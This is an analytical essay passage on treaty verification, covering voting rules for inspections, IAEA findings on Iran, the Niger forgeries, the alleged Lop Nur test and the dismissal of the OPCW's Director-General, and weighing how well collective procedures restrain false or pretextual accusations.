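The members of the Biological Weapons Convention faced this choice between 1995 and 2001, when they tried to negotiate a protocol that would give the treaty inspectors. Their 1994 mandate required that the new measures "should not lead to abuse", according to Dando and Whitby (2024), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*. Screening requests was an early concern, and South Africa submitted *Process for screening a request for an investigation of a non-compliance concern* (1997) as a working paper. But the last version of the negotiators' draft still had more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets around disputed wording, by the count of Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*

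One of the bracketed options required three-quarters of the executive council to vote to stop an investigation, as in the chemical treaty, while another required three-quarters to vote to start one. On a council of 51, the size later proposed, any 13 members could have kept an investigation going under the first option or blocked one under the second.

The brackets did not show which governments wanted which option, and a government could have reasons to favour either. NTI, an American non-profit organisation, calls equal rights and duties for all members the "golden rule" of such treaties. If the United States wanted inspectors in Russian or Iranian plants, it had to accept them in American ones.

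*The CWC and the BWC*, a December 2000 editorial in the bulletin of the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons, argued for the blocking vote, saying the rule should ensure that "genuinely merited" investigations went ahead. It asked whether, when there was evidence against particular Soviet sites, a large majority of a diverse council would have voted in a way that some would see as an accusation. Because the Soviet Union did have a secret weapons programme, an approval vote might well have protected a real violator. This argument is strongest against the three-quarters requirement, since 39 votes would have been much harder to find than a bare majority of 26, though some governments would have been unwilling to accuse a superpower under either rule.

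The argument for an approval vote is that inspections can be abused. Natural outbreaks of disease are common, so a hostile government could usually find one on which to base an accusation. The draft dealt with part of this problem by ruling out evidence that came only from the mass media. Inspectors might also learn secrets that a country has every right to keep. Revill, Borrie and Lennane report that the US government worried about secrets in its defences against biological attack, while American drug and biotechnology companies feared the theft of commercial information. An innocent state cannot make information secret again once inspectors have seen it, so on this view the accuser should have to persuade others before an inspection starts.

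In March 2001, the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, proposed a compromise with five different rules, which Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) set out in *The Composite Protocol Text*:

| What the requesting state wants investigated | Rule | Votes needed if all 51 members vote |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged use of biological weapons on its own territory | Goes ahead unless three-quarters vote to stop it | 39 to stop |
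| A suspicious outbreak on its own territory | Goes ahead unless two-thirds vote to stop it | 34 to stop |
| Alleged use on another state's territory | Goes ahead unless a simple majority votes to stop it | 26 to stop |
| A suspicious outbreak on another state's territory | Goes ahead only if a simple majority approves | 26 to start |
| A facility | Goes ahead only if a simple majority approves | 26 to start |

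The rules become stricter as the burden on the accused state grows. A government that invites investigators to its own territory places little burden on the state it accuses, and it risks exposure if it has faked the evidence. If China and North Korea had made such a request during the Korean War, investigators would have visited the places where people had planted false evidence. A facility investigation sends foreigners into a laboratory in the accused state, so Tóth required a majority in favour before one could start.

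The third and fourth rules look like opposites but are almost identical. Pearson and colleagues report that only members "present and voting" would count, which takes abstentions and absences out of the sum. A majority to stop and a majority to start then give different results only when the vote is tied or the council fails to vote at all. (A summary by Brugger, in *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text*, describes the majorities as shares of the whole council, in which case abstentions would matter again.)

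The rule for facilities departed most from the chemical treaty. According to Brugger's summary, Tóth kept much of that treaty's timetable but replaced its blocking vote with one that the accuser had to win. He also gave the accused state the final say over access and let it refuse sampling. A hidden weapons plant would therefore have had the strongest protection of anything on the list, although it is also what inspectors are least likely to find any other way.

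Pearson and colleagues, who supported the compromise, stressed that in all five cases an investigation would take place if the council decided it should. That is true, but it leaves out the main dispute, which was over how many members' votes that decision should require.

The compromise failed within months. Seven states, including China, Iran and Pakistan, called for a return to the bracketed draft. In July 2001 the United States rejected Tóth's text, saying it would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. According to Dando and Whitby, Donald Mahley, the ambassador who delivered the rejection, wrote in 2010 that a protocol had never been a priority for senior American leaders.

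The voting rules are hard to blame for this outcome. The United States would have needed the support of only half the council to keep investigators out of an American laboratory, but that did not reassure it. One reason may be that Tóth's text also provided for routine visits to declared sites, which needed no vote.

### A fixed number of inspections and no vote

Those visits had yearly limits instead. The secretariat could make no more than 120 visits of all kinds a year, including 60 to 90 to declared sites chosen at random. No country would receive more than seven random visits a year, and no site more than three in five years. Because the choice was random, a government could not aim these random visits at a rival.

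Older agreements set quotas on the inspections one state could aim at another. The 1987 INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of ground-launched missiles, let each side make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. The Vienna Document, an agreement on military openness among European, North American and Central Asian states, obliges each state to accept up to three inspections a year of areas within its territory, with no more than one from any single state. Neither agreement requires a council to vote on whether the reasons for an inspection are good enough.

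A quota limits how much one state can harass another with inspections. Under the Vienna Document, a hostile neighbour can send only one inspection team a year, however many complaints it makes. The test-ban treaty has a looser limit, since no state has to accept two inspections at once. A quota also discourages governments from wasting an inspection on a rumour, although this effect weakens towards the end of the year if unused inspections expire.

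Quotas may also reduce the stigma that has helped keep governments from requesting challenge inspections. When a state is entitled to several inspections a year and normally uses them, asking for one is no longer an accusation. This is close to what Britain wanted for the chemical treaty. Routine use also makes an inspection less useful for propaganda, because the requesting state does not have to allege anything.

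However, the inspected state's friends can use up a quota. Three friendly governments could each inspect a Vienna Document state in January, and that state could then refuse everyone else until the following year. The INF Treaty avoided this problem because it had only two parties, but its short-notice inspections covered only sites the parties had listed, so an inspector could not use one to look for a secret missile factory.

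A quota also does not stop a single well-timed pretext. A government that wants to embarrass a rival just before a vote on sanctions, or to look inside a particular building, needs only one inspection, and the quota guarantees it. A treaty could combine the two methods by allowing each state one inspection a year without a vote and requiring approval for any more. That would stop a campaign of repeated requests, but a government with a carefully planned pretext could still use the one inspection it gets without a vote.

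## Does requiring a collective finding restrain a determined accuser?

The third check, a collective finding, keeps the accuser from deciding alone whether the accused state broke the treaty. The IAEA has the longest record of such findings. Its dealings with Iran indicate that a collective finding can restrain an accuser that needs other governments' help, for example to impose sanctions, but has little effect on one that is ready to bomb the accused state.

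### From the inspectors to the Security Council

States that join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without having nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement, which sets out what IAEA inspectors may check. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, inspectors "shall report any non-compliance" to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must tell the state to correct it and must report the case to the IAEA's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions on the state or authorise force against it.

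The safeguards agreements give the Board more discretion. Under paragraph 18, it can require a state to take any step that is "essential and urgent" for verifying that nuclear material has not been diverted to weapons. Under paragraph 19, it may report a state to the Security Council if the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", but it must first give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it.

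Carlson (2022) explains in *IAEA safeguards* that paragraph 19 uses a double negative because the negotiators thought inspectors would rarely be able to prove diversion. The wording therefore lets the Board act on strong suspicion. Carlson thinks the Board should still be persuaded that diversion is more likely than not, unless the state refuses to cooperate, which can be a serious enough breach by itself. The accused state therefore carries part of the burden of proof, which reduces the benefit of hiding evidence but disadvantages an innocent state with poor records.

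The Board has 35 members and decides most questions, including whether to make a finding, by a simple majority of those present and voting. With enough abstentions, a finding could pass by two votes to one. Accusers with seats on the Board can draft the resolution and vote for it.

This procedure should filter out pretexts because the outcome depends on people who do not share the accuser's motive. The inspectors must report facts that support the accusation, and a majority of governments must accept it after hearing the accused state.

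The need for a collective finding delayed the United States for almost two years in its case against Iran. In 2003, the Bush administration pressed the IAEA's staff to use the word "non-compliance" in a report on Iran, believing this would automatically send the case to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and did not want that yet. According to *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay 2016), the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, got legal advice that he could choose the wording, and wrote "breaches" instead. The staff also avoided the word "non-compliance" in later cases, leaving it to the governments on the Board.

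### Two votes on Iran, 2005 and 2006

On 24 September 2005, the Board voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance. Allegations that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities had emerged three years earlier. Kerr notes in *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures* that the resolution did not specify when the Board would refer the case to the Security Council. The Board referred it on 4 February 2006, by 27 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions.

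The country lists from the IAEA (2005) and Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2006) show that Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka and Yemen abstained on the finding but voted for the referral. No government that took part in both votes supported the finding but not the referral.

The accusers had to work for those extra votes. Winning over Russia and China was one of the main reasons the United States and the Europeans had supported Russian diplomacy with Iran over the preceding months, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*. Under the final compromise, the Security Council would take no action until after the Board's next meeting in March. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December.

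### What the Board found in June 2025

A 2015 agreement limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left it in 2018, and Iran later cut back inspectors' access. From 2019, the IAEA asked Iran to explain uranium particles at places it had never declared as nuclear sites. In November 2024, the agency's Board asked for a full report on these questions, which it received on 31 May 2025.

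On 12 June, the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. According to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025), 19 members voted for the resolution, which the United States, Britain, France and Germany had drafted. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 members abstained, and two did not vote.

The finding was mostly about the past. In its resolution *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA Board noted that three undeclared sites had belonged to a secret nuclear programme that Iran ran "until the early 2000s". Iran had kept leftover material or contaminated equipment at one of them until 2018 and then moved it to an unknown place. It had also cleaned up sites before inspectors could examine them and given explanations that made no technical sense.

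From this the Board drew three conclusions:

- Iran's failure to cooperate since 2019 was non-compliance.
- The IAEA could not verify that no material had gone into weapons.
- The IAEA's inability to give assurance that the programme was peaceful raised questions for the Security Council.

It put off deciding when to report Iran to the Security Council and expressed support for the talks then under way between Iran and the United States.

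The Board did not find that Iran was building a nuclear weapon. The May report stated that the IAEA had "no credible indications" of an ongoing, undeclared programme of the earlier kind, a statement in Iran's favour that the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* called critical. The Board left this statement out of its resolution, although it repeated many of the report's other conclusions, including that the IAEA could not rule out a diversion of material to weapons, and noted the Director General's concern about Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium.

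Iran's defence did not really answer the finding. The test in paragraph 19 is whether the IAEA can verify that there was no diversion, and it could not do that while Iran withheld explanations. The *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, from Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna, argues instead that the absence of any evidence of diversion confirms that the programme is peaceful.

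### Did the Board supply a pretext?

Iran responded to the finding on the same day by announcing a new uranium enrichment plant "in a secure location", as Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025) reports. The next day, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear and military sites. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran was weeks away from a bomb. On 17 June, while the United States was considering whether to join in, Vice President JD Vance posted that the IAEA, "hardly a right-wing organization", had found Iran in violation of its obligations. Five days later, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, according to RTÉ's *Who is going to inspect Iran's nuclear sites now?*

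Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, accused the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, of writing a biased report that Western governments had turned into a resolution. Baghaei wrote in a post quoted by Dawn that Israel had then used the resolution as a "final pretext" for war. Grossi told Al Jazeera that calling an IAEA report a green light for an attack was "absolutely absurd" (The National, 2025). He told CNN that the report had contained nothing new and that military action was a political decision unconnected with it (Iran International, *IAEA chief says Iran nuclear report 'not new'*, 2025).

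Israel had been preparing to attack Iran for months before the finding, so the order of events alone does not show that the finding led to the attack. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, writes that the finding "seemed to mark the beginning of a serious escalation". However, The Week's *Operation against Iranian nukes was planned for April 2025 not sudden* (2025) reports that Netanyahu said he gave the order in November 2024 and first set the attack for April. Netanyahu had an interest in appearing resolute, but other evidence supports his account. American intelligence agencies noticed the preparations in late 2024 and warned that Israel would probably strike in the first half of 2025, according to The Nightly's *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year*.

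*The Israel–Iran War*, published by the BESA Center, an Israeli think tank, gives coordination with Washington as another explanation for the date of Israel's attack. President Trump had set a 60-day limit for the talks with Iran, and Israel attacked the day after it expired.

So the finding did not cause the decision to attack. It could still have influenced the exact day or made the attack easier to defend abroad, but the public evidence is not enough to tell whether it did either. Vance's post shows that an American leader used the finding to argue for war after the war had begun. This is a weaker claim than Baghaei's charge, but Grossi's answer does not rebut it, because a report can be useful to an attacker whatever its author intended.

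Israel had no seat on the IAEA Board but could still use its finding against Iran. Four other governments had correctly claimed that Iran was not explaining old uranium traces, and the Board had examined that claim. Netanyahu justified Israel's attack with a different claim, that Iran was about to have a bomb, which the Board had not endorsed. A collective finding covers only the claim in the resolution, but any government can then cite it in support of a stronger claim.

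A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring every finding to repeat the inspectors' main conclusions in the accused state's favour. If the Board's resolution had included the "no credible indications" sentence, Vance's argument would have been easier to answer, though Israel would presumably have attacked anyway.

### Fifteen months to a referral

In July 2025, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. UN sanctions returned at the end of September through a process that did not depend on the Board. The Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 agreement let a party to that agreement start a 30-day countdown, after which the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany started the countdown in August, and only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted.

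In November, the Board passed another resolution urging Iran to cooperate. Iran then cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, the Board had still not reported Iran to the Security Council. American leaders also gave reasons for the war beyond the treaty. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth suggested that one motive was revenge for an Iranian attempt to kill Trump, according to Air Force Times' *Trump approved Iran operation after Netanyahu argued for joint killing of Khamenei*.

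The Board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four sponsors told the Board that it had held off on reporting Iran at five earlier meetings to give the country time to change course. The step from finding to referral took just over four months in 2005 and 2006, but almost 15 months this time, during which Iran went through two wars.

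The IAEA board's referral of Iran to the UN Security Council will probably achieve little. Russia and China, which voted for the 2006 referral but against this one, can veto any action (Murphy, 2026). Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "political tool" and suggested that inspections were impossible during a war (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That week, the United States had destroyed five Iranian oil tankers, and Iran had struck American targets in Jordan (The Gleaner, 2026).

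The IAEA now knows much less about Iran's programme than it did when the Board made its finding. Before the 2025 attacks, it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. It cannot say how much of this survives, because Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites.

An attack may also make other governments less willing to let inspectors in. *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that they may conclude that openness does not protect them from attack and may even help an enemy choose targets. A collective finding depends on what inspectors can see, so an accuser that attacks during the process makes later findings harder to reach, in that country and perhaps in others.

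### Russia's charge about Ukrainian laboratories

In the Iranian case the accusers won their vote. Russia lost its vote in 2022, and its accusation survived anyway.

Within two weeks of invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia alleged that laboratories there had been developing biological weapons with American money. The United States had openly funded Ukrainian public health and veterinary laboratories since 2005, under a programme meant to keep dangerous germs secure. Russia said captured documents showed the work was military, and some of its officials alleged plans to spread disease through migrating birds. UN disarmament officials said they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but that they had neither the mandate nor the means to investigate.

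The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the IAEA's Board. Under Article V, a member can ask for a consultative meeting of all members, and Russia did so. The meeting took place in Geneva that September and was only the second of its kind. At the first, in 1997, Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft, and the officials in charge reported that they could not reach a definite conclusion.

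The 2022 meeting did no better. It worked by consensus, so Russia, Ukraine and the United States could each block any conclusion, and its final report recorded that members had not agreed.

In October, Russia became the first state to complain to the Security Council under Article VI of the treaty. It proposed that a commission of the Council's 15 members investigate the laboratories. On 2 November, Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even if nobody had opposed it.

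The Council had declined to investigate, but it had not found the charge baseless. An abstaining government might have thought the charge absurd, doubted that a commission including both Russia and the United States could judge their own dispute, or wanted to offend neither country, and the reason cannot be determined from the vote.

Russia could therefore keep saying that its questions were unanswered. It raised them again at the treaty's review conference a few weeks later, and a commission of the Russian parliament endorsed the charge in 2023. The general commanding Russia's chemical and biological defence troops kept repeating it at briefings until his death in December 2024. No international body had ruled the accusation baseless, because none had been able to investigate it.

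Even the IAEA, which can conduct inspections, seldom clears a state completely. It came closest with Iran in December 2015, when the Board closed its consideration of Iran's alleged past weapons work. Findlay points out that the Board did not declare every issue resolved, and that inspectors could not verify some of the alleged activities. Ten years later, Iran argued that the IAEA was improperly reopening the matter. The Arms Control Association found this unconvincing because Iran still had a duty to account for the nuclear material.

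A treaty meant to protect accused states would have to let the deciding body find that an accusation lacked support, rather than merely fail to uphold it. That finding would have to be based on an investigation and made by majority vote, because under a consensus rule the accuser can always block it.

### Do governments vote by alliance?

Critics of collective findings often say that governments vote for their friends, and there is a good deal of evidence for this. Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran feels the heat* reports that observers attributed India's surprise vote against Iran in 2005 to its new relationship with the United States. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, shows that support for non-compliance findings fell with each successive case between 1991 and 2011, and interprets this as a sign of growing politicisation. His later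 article also offers more innocent explanations, such as harder technical questions and more ambiguous data.

| The Board's decision | For | Against | Abstained or did not vote | Share of all 35 members in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding on Iran, September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | 63% |
| Referral of Iran, February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | 77% |
| Finding on Syria and referral, June 2011 | 17 | 6 | 12 | 49% |
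| Finding on Iran, June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 13 | 54% |
| Referral of Iran, September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 9 | 66% |

The Board's voting rule is easy to meet. If it required the same share of members that the test-ban treaty requires to start an inspection, a finding would need 21 of 35 votes, and the findings against Syria in 2011 and Iran in 2025 would both have failed. The stricter rule would have denied Vance a talking point, but Iran's breaches would have been just as real, and a state that obstructed inspectors would have escaped a finding.

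South Korea looks like the clearest case of favouritism. In 2004, it admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it nearly to weapons grade. The IAEA Board regarded the breach as very serious but did not find South Korea in non-compliance. It treated Egypt, another American partner, the same way. Because IAEA members have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance, the Board was free to be lenient.

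But the Board also had a legitimate reason to be lenient. Carlson attributes both countries' failures to problems such as poor training and weak regulation, and argues that the Board may properly decline to make a finding if it is satisfied that no material went into weapons. South Korea explained itself, whereas Iran removed evidence, so even a Board that ignored alliances might have treated them differently.

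The votes also do not follow blocs very closely. Five governments changed from abstaining to voting against Iran within five months in 2005 and 2006. Norway and Albania, both NATO members, abstained on Russia's complaint rather than vote with Washington. RUSI accepts that Iran's complaint about politics on the Board "may technically hold some water", but separates this from the inspectors' findings, which had been consistent under several Directors General. If governments vote by alliance after receiving a sound technical report, they may still clear a guilty ally, but it will be harder for them to find an innocent adversary in violation.

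### The cost of acting alone

Defenders of collective findings reply that even a biased body makes acting alone riskier, because an accuser that attacks without the body's endorsement may lose allies. If this is right, a finding should matter most to governments deciding whether to support or condemn an attack.

Israel's attacks on nuclear sites offer a rough test. In 1981, it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was under IAEA safeguards. There was no finding against Iraq, and the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel. When Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, there was a finding against Iran, and the Western response was mild. The G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, and NATO's secretary-general said he did not consider the American strikes a violation of international law, according to BASIC's *Echoes of the past*.

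The comparison suggests that a state may face a stronger diplomatic backlash if it attacks without a finding, but also that a finding on a narrow point can weaken that backlash. The evidence for both is weak because the cases differed in other ways. The United States criticized the 1981 attack but took part in the 2025 one, and Iran had less support in the West than Iraq did.

The consequences of acting without a collective finding did not deter Israel, which bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007 without first taking the matter to the IAEA. The IAEA's Board found against Syria almost four years later. Russia invaded Ukraine before it asked anyone to rule on its allegations about laboratories there. It later lost a vote to set up a UN commission, which showed how little support it had, but this was a minor setback compared with the burdens of the war it was already fighting.

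Requiring a collective finding restrains accusers that want sanctions more than those that want to use force. Between 2003 and 2006, the United States wanted the whole UN to put pressure on Iran. It could not arrange this alone, so it waited for the IAEA Board of Governors and accepted a further delay to win Russian and Chinese votes. In 2025, Israel wanted to destroy Iran's enrichment plants. It needed aircraft and American support, neither of which depended on a Board vote.

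## Can an independent secretariat expose a false accusation?

International inspectors can expose a false accusation if it includes a specific claim they can check. In March 2003, the IAEA told the UN Security Council that documents behind an American accusation against Iraq were forgeries. The United States invaded Iraq 13 days later. Inspectors can do much less when the physical evidence is too faint to interpret, and almost nothing when the accuser refuses to let them look.

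### What makes a secretariat independent

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids the OPCW's staff to take instructions from governments and forbids governments to try to influence them. The IAEA's Statute has a similar rule. But inspectors come from member states and often return to jobs there. The OPCW generally limits its staff to seven years, so an inspector who annoys a powerful government may soon need work from that government or its allies.

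A secretariat also needs evidence that does not come from the accuser. The CTBTO is the best equipped for this, with 307 certified stations that run continuously. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO)* (2015), local institutions operate the stations under contract, and digital signatures protect the data from tampering. Every member can get the raw data, so a government that distrusts the secretariat's analysis can do its own.

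The OPCW depends more on governments than the IAEA does. Its secretariat cannot start an investigation into an alleged chemical attack by itself, as its head reminded members in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). The IAEA can choose many of the sites it inspects, but still needs tips from governments to find hidden sites.

Samples need a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held them between the site and the laboratory. Without it, the accused state can say that somebody added the poison on the way. The OPCW sends samples from an inspection to at least two laboratories that have passed its tests, and the accused state may keep duplicates. Samples can also be contaminated by accident. A speaker in a training session from PNNL, an American government laboratory, recalled that the IAEA had trouble with contaminated samples in its early work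 and built a clean laboratory with a member state's money.

The other two conditions are secure funding and a head whom governments cannot easily dismiss. The OPCW's funding is insecure because late American payments have left a large budget shortfall and its work in Syria relies on voluntary contributions. Donors can therefore influence which investigations go ahead, even if they never instruct the staff.

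### The forged Niger documents

In 2002, the Bush administration accused Iraq of reviving the nuclear weapons programme that inspectors had dismantled in the 1990s. It said Iraq had sought uranium in Africa and tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Some American officials had doubts from the start. The State Department's intelligence bureau called the African claim "highly dubious" in a dissent quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2004).

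IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away. By March 2003 they had carried out 237 inspections at some 148 locations, mostly without warning, according to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003). The agency had repeatedly asked governments for information it could act on, but received little.

The uranium claim depended mainly on documents that appeared to record a sale by Niger. The IAEA waited months for the source of the claim before American officials briefed it on 4 and 5 February 2003 and handed over the documents. The officials cautioned, "We cannot confirm these reports", according to a timeline released by the U.S. Department of Justice. A week earlier, President Bush had cited British intelligence about African uranium in a speech to Congress.

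The American broadcaster VOA reported that the IAEA obtained genuine correspondence from Niger's government and compared its format, contents and signatures with those of the disputed papers. The forgeries were crude. Sources told CNN (2003) that one signature looked "childlike". Another letter, dated October 2000, was on the stationery of a 1980s military government and was signed in the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than a decade earlier.

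The IAEA gave the United States its analysis on 3 March and informed the Security Council on 7 March. The CIA had received a translation from the State Department only on 7 February. The CIA later explained that the translation did not show the mistakes in format and grammar that pointed to a forgery.

The tubes took more work to investigate. Iraq said it wanted them for rockets, so the IAEA visited sites and studied Iraqi records to check this explanation. It found no evidence of any other intended use. ElBaradei, then its Director General, also told the Security Council that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to turn the tubes into centrifuges. *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake* (Warrick, 2003) notes that Bush had made the centrifuge claim in two major speeches.

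The IAEA warned that the forgeries did not prove that Iraq had never tried to import uranium. By 17 March it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, but it had not had time to finish its review.

### Why the invasion went ahead

On 16 March, Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei "frankly is wrong". Late that night, the US government advised the IAEA to pull its inspectors out of Baghdad, according to an IAEA statement (2003). The invasion began on 20 March.

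Besides the nuclear claims, the American case for war included the accusation that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. That accusation relied partly on an informant known as Curveball, and a separate UN team was responsible for checking it. American officials argued that Iraq was deceiving the inspectors, in which case a clean inspection would prove very little.

But even a complete refutation would probably not have stopped the invasion, because the United States had already moved its army to the Gulf and needed nothing from the IAEA to invade. It wanted the Security Council to authorise force, largely to help allies such as Britain, but gave up seeking authorisation on 17 March when it could not find the votes. ElBaradei's findings may have made those votes harder to get, though France and Russia had declared their opposition before he spoke.

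The accusation later embarrassed the American government. In July 2003, the White House admitted that the uranium claim should not have been in Bush's speech, and the American team that searched Iraq after the invasion found no revived nuclear programme. Neither fact shows that Bush or Cheney knew the claim was false. Whoever forged the papers acted in bad faith, but officials who relied on them could have been careless, or too eager to believe them.

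### A faint signal from Lop Nur

Instruments can sometimes settle an accusation without a site visit. In 1997, seismic readings cleared Russia of a nuclear test by placing the suspicious event far out at sea. The American charge that China tested a weapon on 22 June 2020 near its old test site at Lop Nur has been much harder to resolve.

On 6 February 2026, the day of the accusation, the CTBTO (2026) stated that its sensors had detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test at the time of the alleged test, and that later analysis had not changed this finding. The Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026) reports that China's ambassador in Vienna promptly cited the statement in his country's defence.

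Eleven days later, an American official gave a time for the test, 9:18 GMT, and an approximate magnitude of 2.75. The CTBTO announced the two faint events, 12 seconds apart, only after that, and said it could not determine their cause. The positions it gave are roughly 60 km apart, and neither is precise enough to identify a particular tunnel or shaft.

The two statements are consistent, but anyone who read only the first could easily have thought the CTBTO had cleared China. Its network can identify nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, around 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. In April, the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, said it was "way less confident" below that level, according to Rudaw. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that American officials now say the explosion was equivalent to 10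 tons.

The United States also says that China muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that the most effective decoupling on record, in salt, made a test look 70 times smaller. In rock, the reduction would be only 20 to 40 times, and China's known tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock. A 400-ton explosion there could therefore look like one of 10 to 20 tons.

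Researchers outside the CTBTO have tried to improve on its findings, but they have not settled the matter. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's data for signals resembling those of earlier events in the same region. The region's normal catalogue is complete only above about magnitude 4, and the alleged test would have produced signals about 18 times weaker than an event of that size. Kitov found 30 small events over three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred during the working day in places with a history of such activity, which suggests mining. Kitov did not identify any of them as a nuclear test.

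Satellite images neither supported nor disproved the charge, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. Liang reports that the signal NORSAR analysed had strong compressional waves compared with its shear waves, as a signal from an explosion would. But an earthquake can look the same when the observations come mainly from one good station, so NORSAR could not settle the question.

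Radioactive traces could have settled the question, because they are the only evidence in the CTBTO's network that identifies a nuclear explosion beyond doubt. Radioactive gas can leak through cracks in hard rock even when a cavity has muffled the shock, but neither of the CTBTO's statements mentions such traces. An inspection might find other signs, but the treaty that would allow one is not in force, and most radioactive products of an explosion decay within months.

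China therefore cannot clear its name, and the United States has used the uncertainty to argue against the treaty. In October 2026, the US mission to the UN said that the supposed norm against testing was "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". The technical complaint has some merit, because the negotiators designed the network to detect explosions of at least a kiloton that nobody had tried to hide. On 30 September, the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its detection of decoupled tests, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (Singh, 2026). A government with a sincere concern would do this, but so might one looking for an excuse to resume testing.

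The CTBTO's answer still prevents the United States from credibly claiming that the international sensors confirm a nuclear explosion, and China from claiming that they recorded nothing.

### The dismissal of José Bustani

A government that dislikes what a secretariat is doing can also try to remove its head. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first Director-General. The organization's members unanimously reappointed him in 2000 for a term ending in 2005. In early 2002, the United States accused him of mismanagement and of taking initiatives without consulting governments, and asked Brazil to recall him.

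An American motion of no confidence failed in the executive council that March. The United States then called a special conference of all members, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The United States supplied 22% of the OPCW's budget, so members had reason to fear for the organisation's finances if he stayed.

Bustani said the real reason was his effort to persuade Iraq to join the chemical treaty, which would have brought OPCW inspectors into the country and perhaps weakened the American case for war. John Bolton, who led the campaign against him, maintained that Bustani was incompetent. The timing fits Bustani's account, but the OPCW did have serious financial problems, and the public evidence doesn't show which motive mattered more.

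Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision outside the tribunal's authority. In July 2003, the tribunal rejected that argument and set the dismissal aside. It found the reasons for the dismissal extremely vague and the procedure unfair. It also held that a fixed term protects the head of an organisation from political pressure, and that this protection would disappear if members could end the term whenever they liked.

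The tribunal awarded Bustani his pay for the rest of his term and €50,000 in moral damages. He had not asked for his job back, and his successor had been in office for a year. The ruling helped establish a principle, but it did not protect the secretariat when protection might have mattered. A treaty could do more by allowing dismissal only for serious misconduct and requiring an independent panel to hear the case first.

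### Finding facts and assigning blame in Syria

The OPCW came under attack from the other side over Syria, where Russia was protecting the accused state. It has used separate teams to decide whether a chemical attack took place and who carried it out:

| Team | Started | Question | Source of its mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-Finding Mission | 2014 | Did someone use toxic chemicals as weapons? | OPCW Director-General |
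| Joint Investigative Mechanism, with the UN | 2015 (ended 2017) | Who used them? | UN Security Council |
| Investigation and Identification Team | After a vote in June 2018 | Who used them? | Conference of OPCW members |

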